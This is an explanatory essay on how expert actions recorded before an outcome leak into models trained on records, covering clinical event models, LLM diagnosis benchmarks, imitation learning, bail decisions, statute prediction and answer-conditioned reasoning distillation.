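When a real doctor takes the culture, every simulated future includes one, and the predicted risk jumps from 10% to 40% before the laboratory reports anything. The same jump occurred on the surgical ward in the first section, but here even the earlier 10% was partly a forecast of whether a doctor would become worried. Such a forecast could be useful when the model predicts a culture and nobody has taken one. It would show that doctors usually test patients with similar records, and someone could ask why this patient is different.

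Counting simulated futures gives imprecise risk estimates for rare outcomes. Nagarathnam and colleagues generated 60 futures per patient to predict deaths. With that number, an event with a true risk of 1% has a 55% chance of appearing in none of them. In *EveryQuery*, Chandak, Kondas and colleagues avoid simulation by training a model to predict directly whether a given code will appear. This removes the sampling noise, but a code still appears only if a clinician records it.

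### Delphi-2M and the source of each diagnosis

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants. Each participant's sequence lists the age at which each disease first entered their record, along with sex, body mass, smoking, drinking and death. The sequences contain no tests or treatments. The model predicts the next diagnosis and the time until it occurs.

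Among people of the same sex and similar age, the average AUROC across diseases was 0.76. Some of this accuracy came from diagnoses already in progress. Shmatko and colleagues say that the next event often results from an acute illness, or from doctors refining a diagnosis over weeks or months. In one participant, a series of diagnoses of digestive diseases had raised the predicted risk of pancreatic cancer 19-fold just before doctors diagnosed it. Those earlier diagnoses may have been early effects of the tumour, or provisional diagnoses that doctors made before they found it.

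With a ten-year gap between prediction and diagnosis, the average AUROC was 0.70. It was 0.69 in a separate test that left at least a year between the last input and the first outcome. A one-year gap should exclude most investigations under way at prediction time, so these figures are a better guide to early warning than 0.76. They still don't directly measure accuracy before anyone suspects the disease, because some diagnoses take longer than a year and an earlier diagnosis in the record can reflect an old suspicion.

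Shmatko and colleagues also found a bias that a long gap does not reduce, which comes from the sources of the diagnoses. UK Biobank combines participants' own reports with records from family doctors, hospitals and registries, but not every source covers every participant. Delphi-2M learned these patterns of missing data. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates ten times higher, on average, in people who already had another hospital record. For septicaemia (blood poisoning), which hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher.

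Missing records alone could produce a difference of that size. Suppose 1% of participants get septicaemia, and the hospital records of one group are missing. Only the 7% of cases diagnosed elsewhere remain visible in that group, so its rate appears to be 0.07%, about a fourteenth of the true rate. People who have been in hospital are also often sicker. Shmatko and colleagues think some of the associations are real and others are artefacts.

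A test in Denmark suggests that the artefacts don't account for most of the model's accuracy. Without retraining, Delphi-2M had an average AUROC of 0.67 on 1.93 million Danes, only 0.02 lower than in the British test with a one-year gap. The Danish diagnoses came from hospital registers, so UK Biobank's mixture of sources couldn't help the model, and the data lacked information on smoking, drinking and body mass. In both countries, though, whether someone had any hospital history could still have helped the model rank people.

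Diagnoses can also be a poor substitute for a measurement. A single blood test, HbA1c, predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did with a person's whole diagnostic history.

### Epic's event models

Models that include tests and treatments are closer to the eight-step example. *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer* (Renc, Jia and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such model, ETHOS, and proposed using it to simulate different treatment pathways. That use needs the same caution as the pneumonia model, because records of what doctors chose to do don't by themselves show a patient's risk under a particular treatment.

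Epic adapted some of ETHOS's methods for a much larger dataset. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained models called Comet on 115 billion events from 118 million patients and tested them on 78 tasks. The largest model generally matched or beat models trained for a single task.

One of their tests looks like early detection. For 18 diseases of the liver, pancreas, bile ducts and joints, the researchers took patients who later received the diagnosis and ran the model at several points in the year before. They ended each record before the visit at which the diagnosis first appeared. For most of the diseases, the largest model gave more than half of the patients a risk of at least 10% by the last point. For most, it had flagged over a quarter of the patients weeks earlier.

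Stopping before the final visit removes that visit's tests, but scans and referrals from earlier visits remain. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis can't distinguish predicting a disease from detecting an investigation that doctors had already begun. The model was barely better than chance for acute pancreatitis until the day of diagnosis, but gave much earlier warning of cancer and chronic hepatitis. This difference fits either explanation, because slow diseases leave more time for physical signs to appear and for doctors to become suspicious. A better test would stop each record at the first recorded sign that doctors suspected the disease, such as a scan or specialist referral.

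Curiosity-0826-4B, which has 4.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), has better protection against temporal leakage. It separates when staff take a blood sample from when the result arrives, so a value can't appear before it was available. This also separates the decision to test from the result.

The team also removed the documented main diagnosis from the inputs for predicting how long patients stay in hospital, since doctors may not have settled it at admission. Without it, Curiosity-0826-4B had an average error of 2.77 days, compared with 2.85 for Comet, which had received it. Curiosity is also four times larger than Comet and receives more kinds of data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the diagnosis had helped.

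Nagarathnam and colleagues directly tested how well the model predicts which tests, drugs and procedures staff will order, given a patient's history and the reason for a visit. For numeric laboratory tests during adult hospital stays, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.919, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.657 for hospital procedures and 0.320 for drugs ordered at office visits. A laboratory could use such forecasts to plan its work. They are evidence that the model has learned hospital routine, but they don't show that it can recognise disease.

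The AUROC for predicting death was 0.92 to 0.94 at the start of a hospital stay and 0.82 to 0.85 at the start of hospice care. Clinicians expect every patient entering hospice to die, so that expectation can't help a model rank these patients, which is consistent with the lower AUROC. Hospice patients are also more alike in health, which would lower the AUROC for any model.

None of these tests measures how accurately the models predict before clinicians act. The predictions are made at events such as admissions, discharges and changes of medication, when the record can already contain orders that reflect clinicians' suspicions. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) proposes five checks for generative record models, including an audit for administrative shortcuts such as discharge codes. Nagarathnam and colleagues' summary of what still needs testing includes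 versions of the other four checks, but not the audit.

### Cases written by someone who knew the answer

General language models read text instead of codes, and developers often test them on written-up cases. Stanford Medicine (2026) warns that many claims of physician-level performance rest on narrow or controlled tests of this kind.

The best-known cases are the diagnostic puzzles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published for decades. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave 143 of them to OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases.

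Doctors who write case reports know the diagnosis when they choose which findings to include. Suppose 80% of patients with psittacosis, a lung infection that people catch from birds, keep a bird, compared with 5% of other pneumonia patients. Learning that a patient keeps a bird multiplies the odds of psittacosis by 16. Suppose also that doctors always mention the bird when the diagnosis is psittacosis, but mention it for only one in ten of the other pneumonia patients who keep one. Reading about a bird in a case report then multiplies the odds by 160 (80% against 0.5%). The extra factor of ten comes from the doctors' judgement about what matters, which is an example of informative presence in prose.

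Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians had cleaned up the cases used in several of their tests, and that the results may therefore overstate how well models do with messier data.

### When the model has to ask the questions

*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) measured part of this help with a method called CRAFT-MD. A language model played the patient in each of 2,000 written cases, mostly from US medical licensing questions, and the model under test had to take the history by asking it questions. A third model graded the diagnosis, and medical experts checked a sample of the conversations.

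| What GPT-4 received | Correct with four options | Correct without options |
|---|---|---|
| The whole written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A conversation with the simulated patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| A summary of that conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

With both kinds of help removed, accuracy on the same cases fell from 82% to 26%. Without answer options, the summary recovered less than one of the 22 percentage points lost. It should have restored GPT-4's accuracy if the model had collected the right facts but struggled to combine them across a long conversation. Most of the missing information had probably never come up in the conversation, or had lost detail when the simulated patient put it in everyday language.

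Even in this test, the model got some help from the case's author, because the simulated patient answered from the written case. A real patient might talk at length about an unrelated problem, such as a sore knee.

Two later studies found similar drops in accuracy. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* repeated the design with neurosurgery board questions. Accuracy fell when conversations replaced written cases, even though the models also had structured access to objective clinical data. In an Oxford study of ten medical conditions (described in Science News, *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*), chatbots identified the condition about 95% of the time from the written scenario, but less than 35% of the time when people presented the scenario in conversation. Part of that drop came from the people, who may not have known which details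 to mention.

The drop isn't inevitable. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested a Google model built to take histories itself. According to a table in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), the model's first diagnosis was correct in 78% of 159 scenarios with patient actors, compared with 66% for primary care doctors. The same table reports that in a 2026 study by Saab and colleagues, where the conversations also included skin photographs, heart tracings and documents, Gemini 2.0 Flash's first three diagnoses included the correct one in 80% of cases, compared with 68% for doctors.

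In both studies, the doctors had to use an unfamiliar text chat, which probably held them back, and the actors worked from prepared scenarios. Still, a model can learn to take a patient's history, so GPT-4's result in CRAFT-MD doesn't reflect a general limit of language models.

### Raw emergency and hospital records

Brodeur and colleagues also used the records of 76 real emergency patients in Boston, without rewriting them. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians each suggested diagnoses at three stages of care. Two other physicians, who didn't know whether a list came from a person or a model, graded the answers. An earlier version of the study, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, lists what the record contained at each stage:

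| Stage | What staff had written | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | Doctor's history, examination and reasoning | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | Admitting doctor's assessment and plan | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The percentages show how often a list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. The model and the two physicians read the same notes, so the comparison is fair in that respect. It shows that o1 could make better use of the notes, especially at triage. By the time of admission, o1's lists included such a diagnosis for two more patients than the first physician's did.

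But the scores also reflect the work of the staff who saw the patient. If the triage nurse's presumptive diagnosis was right half the time, a program that copied it would score 50%. That program would be equivalent to an orders-only model, and comparing its score with o1's would show how much o1 added. The correct answers aren't fully independent of the staff's work either, since the physicians who set them read the whole record, including the treating doctors' conclusions.

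In a 2026 study by Ferber and colleagues, also listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, AI agents built on GPT-4o and o1-preview worked through 574 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV. The agents used a simulated record system and had to request procedures themselves. On the 311 cases that doctors also attempted, the agents' diagnoses were correct 87.8% of the time and the doctors' 78.1%. The agents also requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for the doctors.

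The patient's side of the conversation could still reflect hindsight, because the researchers generated it from discharge summaries. Doctors write those summaries once they know what was wrong, so the simulated patient may have described the symptoms that turned out to matter. The cases also covered only eight diagnoses, which makes the task easier than diagnosing patients on an ordinary shift.

These language models are all old now, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher on all these tests. The gap between written cases and conversations may also have narrowed. There is some newer evidence that real records remain harder than exams. Medical Economics (2026) reports that models did worse on BRIDGE, a benchmark built from health records, case reports and consultations, than on licensing questions. A stronger model's scores would still be hard to interpret, because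 stronger and weaker models get the same help from the notes.

### What a good score supports

Written cases can reasonably be defended, since medical schools and licensing boards also use them to judge doctors. If a model and a doctor read the same case, the case writer's choices help both, so the comparison is a fair test of reasoning from given findings. Those choices may help the model more, though. Johri and colleagues suggest that models may have trained mostly on text that resembles written cases, which would make them unusually good at reading that format. Exams are also not the only evidence of a doctor's skill, because doctors spend years examining patients under supervision before working alone.

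The case for testing on raw notes is stronger, because a second-opinion tool will have the doctor's notes whenever anyone uses it. But it would be a mistake to cite the 81.6% at admission as evidence for a tool that assesses patients before anyone has examined them.

| Test | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Written case with answer options | The model knows the disease and can pick it out |
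| Written case without options | It can name the disease once someone has selected the findings |
| Simulated patient or actor | It can collect a history from someone who answers from a prepared case |
| Raw record with staff's notes | It can give a useful second opinion at that stage of care |
| Record that ends before staff showed suspicion | It can find signs of disease before anyone has acted on them |

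Testing even the last claim requires patients who turn out to have nothing seriously wrong. Every patient in Brodeur and colleagues' emergency study was ill enough for doctors to admit them, and every journal puzzle ends in a diagnosis. A model that flagged serious disease in everyone would score no worse on those tests, but in a waiting room it would lead to scans for many healthy people.

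## Learning from expert records outside medicine

Drivers, judges and mathematicians also act on what they know or expect, and developers train models on records of what they did. The problem seen in hospitals should recur wherever four conditions hold:

1. The expert knows something that the record lacks.
2. The expert acts on that knowledge.
3. The action enters the record before the outcome that the model has to predict.
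4. People use the model where the action is absent, or where the model itself chooses the action.

The blood culture prompted by a nurse's worry meets all four if a hospital uses the model to find patients nobody suspects. The outcome can also be an expert's action rather than an event like sepsis. In imitation learning, a system learns to copy recorded decisions, so it predicts the expert's next action, which an earlier action can reveal.

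| Case | Hidden knowledge | Expert acts on what they know | Action recorded before the outcome | In use, the action is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver whose brake light is visible | No | Yes | Yes | The model's own |
| Expert who was told the task | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model's own |
| Judge who detains a defendant | Yes | Yes | No outcome follows | Absent |
| Police charge named in a court text | Unclear | Yes | Often | Absent in new cases |
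| Solution written with the answer in view | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model's own |

### A driving model that waits for its own brake light

The best-known example in imitation learning comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes two hypothetical models that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard hidden.

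Suppose the driver brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten images a second. The brake light on the dashboard is on in 29 of those 30 images, so the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only for the first one. A model that learns this rule will do very well on recorded driving. On the road it won't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the model brakes. A model that can't see the dashboard drives better despite having less information, because it has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

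De Haan and colleagues tested this idea in five simulated tasks, including driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop and playing the Atari game Pong. In one version of each task, the learner also received the expert's previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small symbol on the screen. Learners given this information needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, or never reached it. In Pong, the learner given the previous action predicted the expert's moves better in recordings held out from training, but it scored lower when it played.

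They also cite results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without information about where the car had just been:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model that did worse on the recordings did better on all three driving measures, though the collision counts varied a lot. A developer who chose between the two models by their accuracy on past data would pick the one that drove worse.

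The first condition fails here because the camera shows the pedestrian as well as the light. The learner has all the information it needs to drive well, so it can improve by ignoring the misleading input. De Haan and colleagues trained one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, then searched for the subset of inputs that worked best. They searched either by letting the network act and recording its score, or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the network's actions varied most between subsets.

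Letting the network act worked well, and in the car and robot tasks it nearly closed the gap within tens of attempts. Asking the expert helped in those two tasks but not in the Atari games, possibly because agreeing with an expert doesn't guarantee a good score. The search also needs inputs that represent the brake light separately from everything else, which a raw camera image doesn't do.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still calls these failures a standing hazard. For example, a driving model that sees its own speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Researchers have found separate fixes for several such cases, but nobody has shown that a fix for one case works in another. Some researchers dispute the causal explanation and blame feedback, in which a learner's own actions take it into situations that the expert's recordings don't cover.

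### When the learner can't see what the expert knew

Hiding an input doesn't help if the expert relied on something that was never recorded. Let x be the recorded information, u what only the expert knows, and a the action. The expert chooses according to P(a | x, u). A learner that sees only x and a can at best learn the average

P(a | x) = Σ_u P(a | x, u) P(u | x).

*RAIL* (2026) studies teachers that see more than their students. It gives a condition under which the student loses nothing by seeing less: the teacher's action must be independent of u, the information only the teacher has, once x, the information both have, is known. Otherwise, two situations can look identical to the student and still require different actions.

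A further error appears when the learner takes several actions in a row. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this error in sequence models, such as language models and generative record models. Each of the expert's actions is evidence about u, because the expert knew u when choosing it. A model trained on the expert's records treats its own actions as evidence about u too, although they provide none.

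In a simple example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on these records has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. Because the opened box always contained the prize in the records, the model then predicts with certainty that its box does too, although the true probability is 50%.

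In a longer example, there are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Here u is the identity of the best machine and o is whether the chosen machine pays. The model can update its estimate of u in two ways:

- own choice treated as evidence: P(u | a, o) ∝ P(u) P(a | u) P(o | u, a)
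- own choice treated as an intervention: P(u | do(a), o) ∝ P(u) P(o | u, a)

The notation do(a) means that somebody set the action without knowing u, so the term P(a | u) drops out. Suppose the model happens to choose machine 3 and wins nothing:

| Probability that machine 3 is the best | Choice treated as evidence | Choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 20% | 20% |
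| After choosing, before the result | 60% | 20% |
| After it pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

The model that treats its choice as evidence ends up assigning machine 3 a higher probability of being the best than it did at the start, even though the machine didn't pay. Each choice of machine 3 multiplies its odds against any other machine by six, and each failure cuts them to a third, so the odds double with every failed try. After ten failures in a row on machine 3, the model would assign a 99.6% probability to that machine being the best.

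Ortega and colleagues ran three 20-round simulations of each method. When the model treated its choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three simulations. When it treated them as interventions, it chose the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds in all three.

A hospital could have the same problem if it let a generative record model place orders. In the earlier example of a man with a fever, a doctor's order for a blood culture raised the man's predicted risk of sepsis from 10% to 40%. If the model had ordered the culture itself, the order would not be evidence that a doctor was worried, and the predicted risk should stay at 10% until the result arrives. This is conjecture, since Ortega and colleagues' demonstration used slot machines rather than patients.

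### Asking the expert during training

Dropping P(a | u) is easy in the slot machine example because we know how the expert chooses. A network trained on records gives only the probability of the next item after a given history, which isn't enough to calculate the correction.

Ortega and colleagues therefore propose changing the training so that the learner predicts the expert's action and then takes its own. An expert who knows u reveals what they would have done, and training penalises the learner for giving that action a low probability. Because the learner's own actions are in the history, it learns that they carry no information about u.

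This resembles an older method called DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations that a learner gets itself into. DAgger was designed for unfamiliar situations, and it becomes less necessary as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. But when information is hidden from the learner, it still needs the expert's help however much data it has.

The main limitation is that the expert has to be available during training. With recorded demonstrations alone, training fails as soon as the learner chooses differently from the expert, because the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Developers can't switch to another recording that begins with the learner's choice, because that expert may have known something different. Ortega and colleagues described this as an open problem in 2021. Old hospital records have the same limitation, because nobody can ask the doctor what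 they would have done after a different order.

The error matters less if later observations quickly reveal u, and it shouldn't arise if the expert has no hidden information. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) has a language model begin a task and a stronger model take over at a random step. The stronger model continues from the same history, so its advantage is skill rather than hidden information.

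### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

A judge who thinks a defendant won't return for trial may set bail that the defendant can't pay. A developer who wants to predict who would miss their trial then has no outcome for the people who stayed in jail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with the bail example that Lakkaraju and colleagues used in 2017.

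Detention differs from anticipatory action as a source of leakage. A culture order gives the model an extra input, whereas detention removes the trial outcome that would have followed release. The third condition therefore fails, and developers can't use detained people to train the model in the ordinary way. Everyone left in the training data was released, so the model can't use the release decision to tell them apart.

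Information that the judge has but the records lack can still distort the predictions. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records, but 400 of them behave in court in a way that worries the judge. If released, 60% of those 400 would miss their trial, compared with 10% of the other 600. The judge detains 300 of the 400.

Of the 700 people released, 120 (17%) miss their trial. If the judge had released all 1,000, 300 (30%) would have. A model trained on the released defendants will predict 17% for anyone with this record, which is too low for a court that plans to use the model instead of the judge's impression. As with asthma in the pneumonia data, the experts' precautions make a group look safer than it would be without them.

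Nobody can correct this from the records alone. The overall rate could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the 300 detained people would have missed their trial, to 42%, if all of them would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains ranges for certain measures of error when a judge sees more than the record contains. To get a single answer, it assumes that release is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same record, and that everyone has some chance of release.

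Differences between judges can help in courts that assign cases almost at random, because strict and lenient judges there see similar defendants. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how Lakkaraju and colleagues and Kleinberg and colleagues used these differences. Their "contraction" method uses an algorithm to select additional people to detain from those a lenient judge released, until the detention rate matches a stricter judge's. Researchers can then compare the algorithm's outcomes with the stricter judge's. The algorithms did better than some of the judges.

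This can't show what would happen to people whom every judge detains. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some defendants may not be eligible for bail. It proposes using the experts' agreement to fill in the missing outcomes. If judges consistently detain a certain kind of defendant, the developer assumes the judges were right. This deliberately puts expert judgement into the labels, including any mistakes the judges share.

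Lending has a similar problem, but the hidden knowledge may belong to the loan applicant rather than the expert. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that people decide whether to accept a loan offer partly based on private information. A lender sees repayments only from those who accept.

Bail could also produce the kind of judgement dependence seen in medicine. A judge who is slightly worried might set a high amount, which the defendant pays. A model given that amount as an input could learn to detect the judge's worry, which would make it less useful for advising a judge who hasn't yet set an amount. This is a conjecture based on how bail works, not a measured effect.

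### Court texts that name the law

A model that predicts which laws apply to the facts of a case could help lawyers, or people who can't afford a lawyer. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) found in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* that the texts in two widely used datasets sometimes name the laws that the model is supposed to predict.

One dataset has more than 66,000 cases from India's Supreme Court and High Courts, and the model must choose from 100 sections of the Indian Penal Code. The other has 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the model must identify which of ten articles the state allegedly violated. In one Indian text, the police registered an offence under Sections 498A, 506B and 324, two of which are among the three correct answers. Another text includes all three of its correct answers.

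A police charge is an anticipatory action, because an officer chose the sections before the court ruled. Other passages describe what courts said later, and including them in a model for new cases would be temporal leakage. It is unclear whether the first condition holds, because the officer may have heard things from witnesses that are not in the text, or may have chosen the sections from the same facts that are available to the model.

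The intended use matters here as much as it does for hospital notes. Someone who describes their situation before going to the police has no charge to enter. A defence lawyer may already have the charge sheet, so a model built for that lawyer could fairly use it as input, but a prediction that only repeats the charge wouldn't help the lawyer much.

Pawar and colleagues' remedy was to mask every number in the text. They didn't try to mask only the references to laws, because courts write these in many different ways and a filter would miss some. Their method also removes dates and sums of money, which they expected to matter little. They then trained a model that gives more weight to the sentences most relevant to each law. The scores below are macro-averaged F1, which combines how many predicted laws are correct with how many correct laws the model finds, and counts each law equally:

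| | Indian cases | European cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pawar and colleagues' model, numbers masked | 0.355 | 0.763 |
| Best earlier model in their comparison | 0.389 | 0.781 |

It isn't clear whether the earlier models read masked or unmasked text, so the small gaps could come from leakage or from better models. Pawar and colleagues report no results for their own model on unmasked text. They noticed the leakage while inspecting random cases and didn't count how often it occurred. The study therefore shows that the leakage exists but not how much it inflates accuracy.

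Masking numbers may also leave the answer visible in words. One European text has "the prohibition of discrimination", the title of Article 14, next to the article's number.

### Solutions written with the answer in view

Developers often train language models on worked solutions to problems. When a model can't solve a problem, they may show it the correct answer, ask for a solution that reaches it, and keep the solution if its final answer is right. All four conditions hold here because the writer knows the answer, the writer chooses steps to fit it, the steps come before the final answer, and the trained model must later write its own steps without knowing the answer.

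Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured the effect. They had the model Qwen3-8B solve the same 935 mathematics problems twice, once without the answer and once with the answer and a request to reach it. They kept only correct solutions and trained a copy of the model on each set. They did the same for programming, where the "answer" was a reference program. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

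| Test | Trained on solutions written without the answer | Trained on solutions written with it |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Harder competition problems (AIME 2024–2025) | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 68.3 | 58.8 |

The original model scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Training on solutions written with the answer lowered this score substantially, but training on solutions written without the answer did not. There was no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. Across eight models, the loss on MATH-500 ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 percentage points.

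Checking the final answer can't detect this problem, because every solution in both sets is correct. When the writer could see the answer, 47% of solutions stated it within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% when the writer could not. Lee and colleagues took the solutions that stated the answer early and deleted the line where it first appeared. A model trained on the edited solutions scored 88.8%, up from 64.2%.

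Telling the writer to reach the answer did more damage than showing the writer the answer. The trained model scored 90.7% when the instructions asked the writer to derive the answer before stating it, compared with 93.7% and 94.3% under two more neutral instructions. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that telling a model to suppress a visible answer made its reasoning depend more on that answer. It worked better to give the model an outline of the reasoning with the answer's content removed.

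These models may be making the slot machine mistake. When a training solution stated its answer early, the writer already knew the answer was right. If the trained model treats its own early guess as equally reliable, it will justify the guess instead of checking it. In Lee and colleagues' data, the model trained on such solutions stated its answer early in 74% of its wrong solutions and 45% of its right ones. This is consistent with the mistake, but hard problems could cause both early guesses and wrong answers, so the link to Ortega and colleagues' analysis is also conjecture.

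Models also express less doubt when they can see the answer. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words such as "wait" and "maybe". The average solution contained about 183 of them when a model worked alone and 9 when it could see a full solution. Training a model on 800 correct unaided solutions lowered its score on the 2024 AIME problems from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training it on 800 correct guided ones lowered it to 20.2%. The guided solutions were also about a sixth as long, so this comparison can't show whether the�score fell further because they expressed less doubt or because they had fewer steps. Length alone doesn't explain Lee and colleagues' result, because shortening the unaided solutions to match the others left the score at 95.0%.

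### Human solutions and useful hints

Human experts usually write up a solution after they have found it. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked former mathematics competitors to solve 50 problems and describe their thinking in detail. A model trained on these solutions got 5.5% of test problems right, compared with 19.3% for one trained on a reasoning model's solutions to the same problems. Three rounds of revision didn't help, even when the writers added headings like "But wait..." to mark obstacles.

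Du and colleagues noticed that people tend to present conclusions before the steps that support them, but don't claim to have found the cause. The two sets of solutions also differed in style and vocabulary, so comparing them provides weaker evidence about hindsight than Lee and colleagues' experiment.

Expert solutions can still be useful if developers change them first. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) had a model expand human solutions by filling in the skipped steps. Because the model had the full solution, it sometimes forced a step to reach the known result. The researchers therefore gave a second version of the model only the intermediate results, and trained the student (the model learning from the expanded solutions) to avoid the kind of steps this version tended to produce. With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, the student's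 chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts rose by up to 31%.

*LeAct* (2026) also works backwards from an expert's actions. It generates reasoning that could explain a game-playing program's moves, then trains a model on the reasoning that passes a filter. This model did better than direct imitation in the larger games tested. Reasoning written in hindsight is therefore not always harmful, and what developers filter out seems to matter.

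In a related method called self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that can see the solution and scores the student's own attempts word by word. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews this work in mathematics and reports that self-distillation can match reinforcement learning while generating far less text, but can narrow the range of reasoning the student produces. Kim and colleagues found that one such method quickly improved performance in chemistry but reduced it in mathematics.

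Giving a teacher more information doesn't always help the student learn more. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had two versions of a small model continue the model's failed attempts. The teacher, which could see the solution, reached the right answer 77% of the time, compared with 37% for the student, which couldn't. But the student can learn only the average of what the teacher would do across all the solutions consistent with what the student sees, as in the formula for P(a | x) above.

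*PAST* (2026) proves that this average can be worthless. Suppose the task is to write ten identical digits, all 0s or all 1s, and the student starts by choosing each digit at random, which gives it a 2 in 1,024 chance of success. The teacher has a digit hidden from the student, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and always succeeds by writing it ten times. At each step, the student sees only its own earlier digits, which carry no information about the hidden one. It can only guess the teacher's next digit, so training does not improve its chance of success.

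The most useful hints seem to be those the student could have produced without help. In *DOPD* (2026), the student performed worse when the teacher was given only final answers than when it was given no extra information. Outlines of the steps, without the detailed working, produced the largest gains for language models, of 8.3 and 10.4 points.
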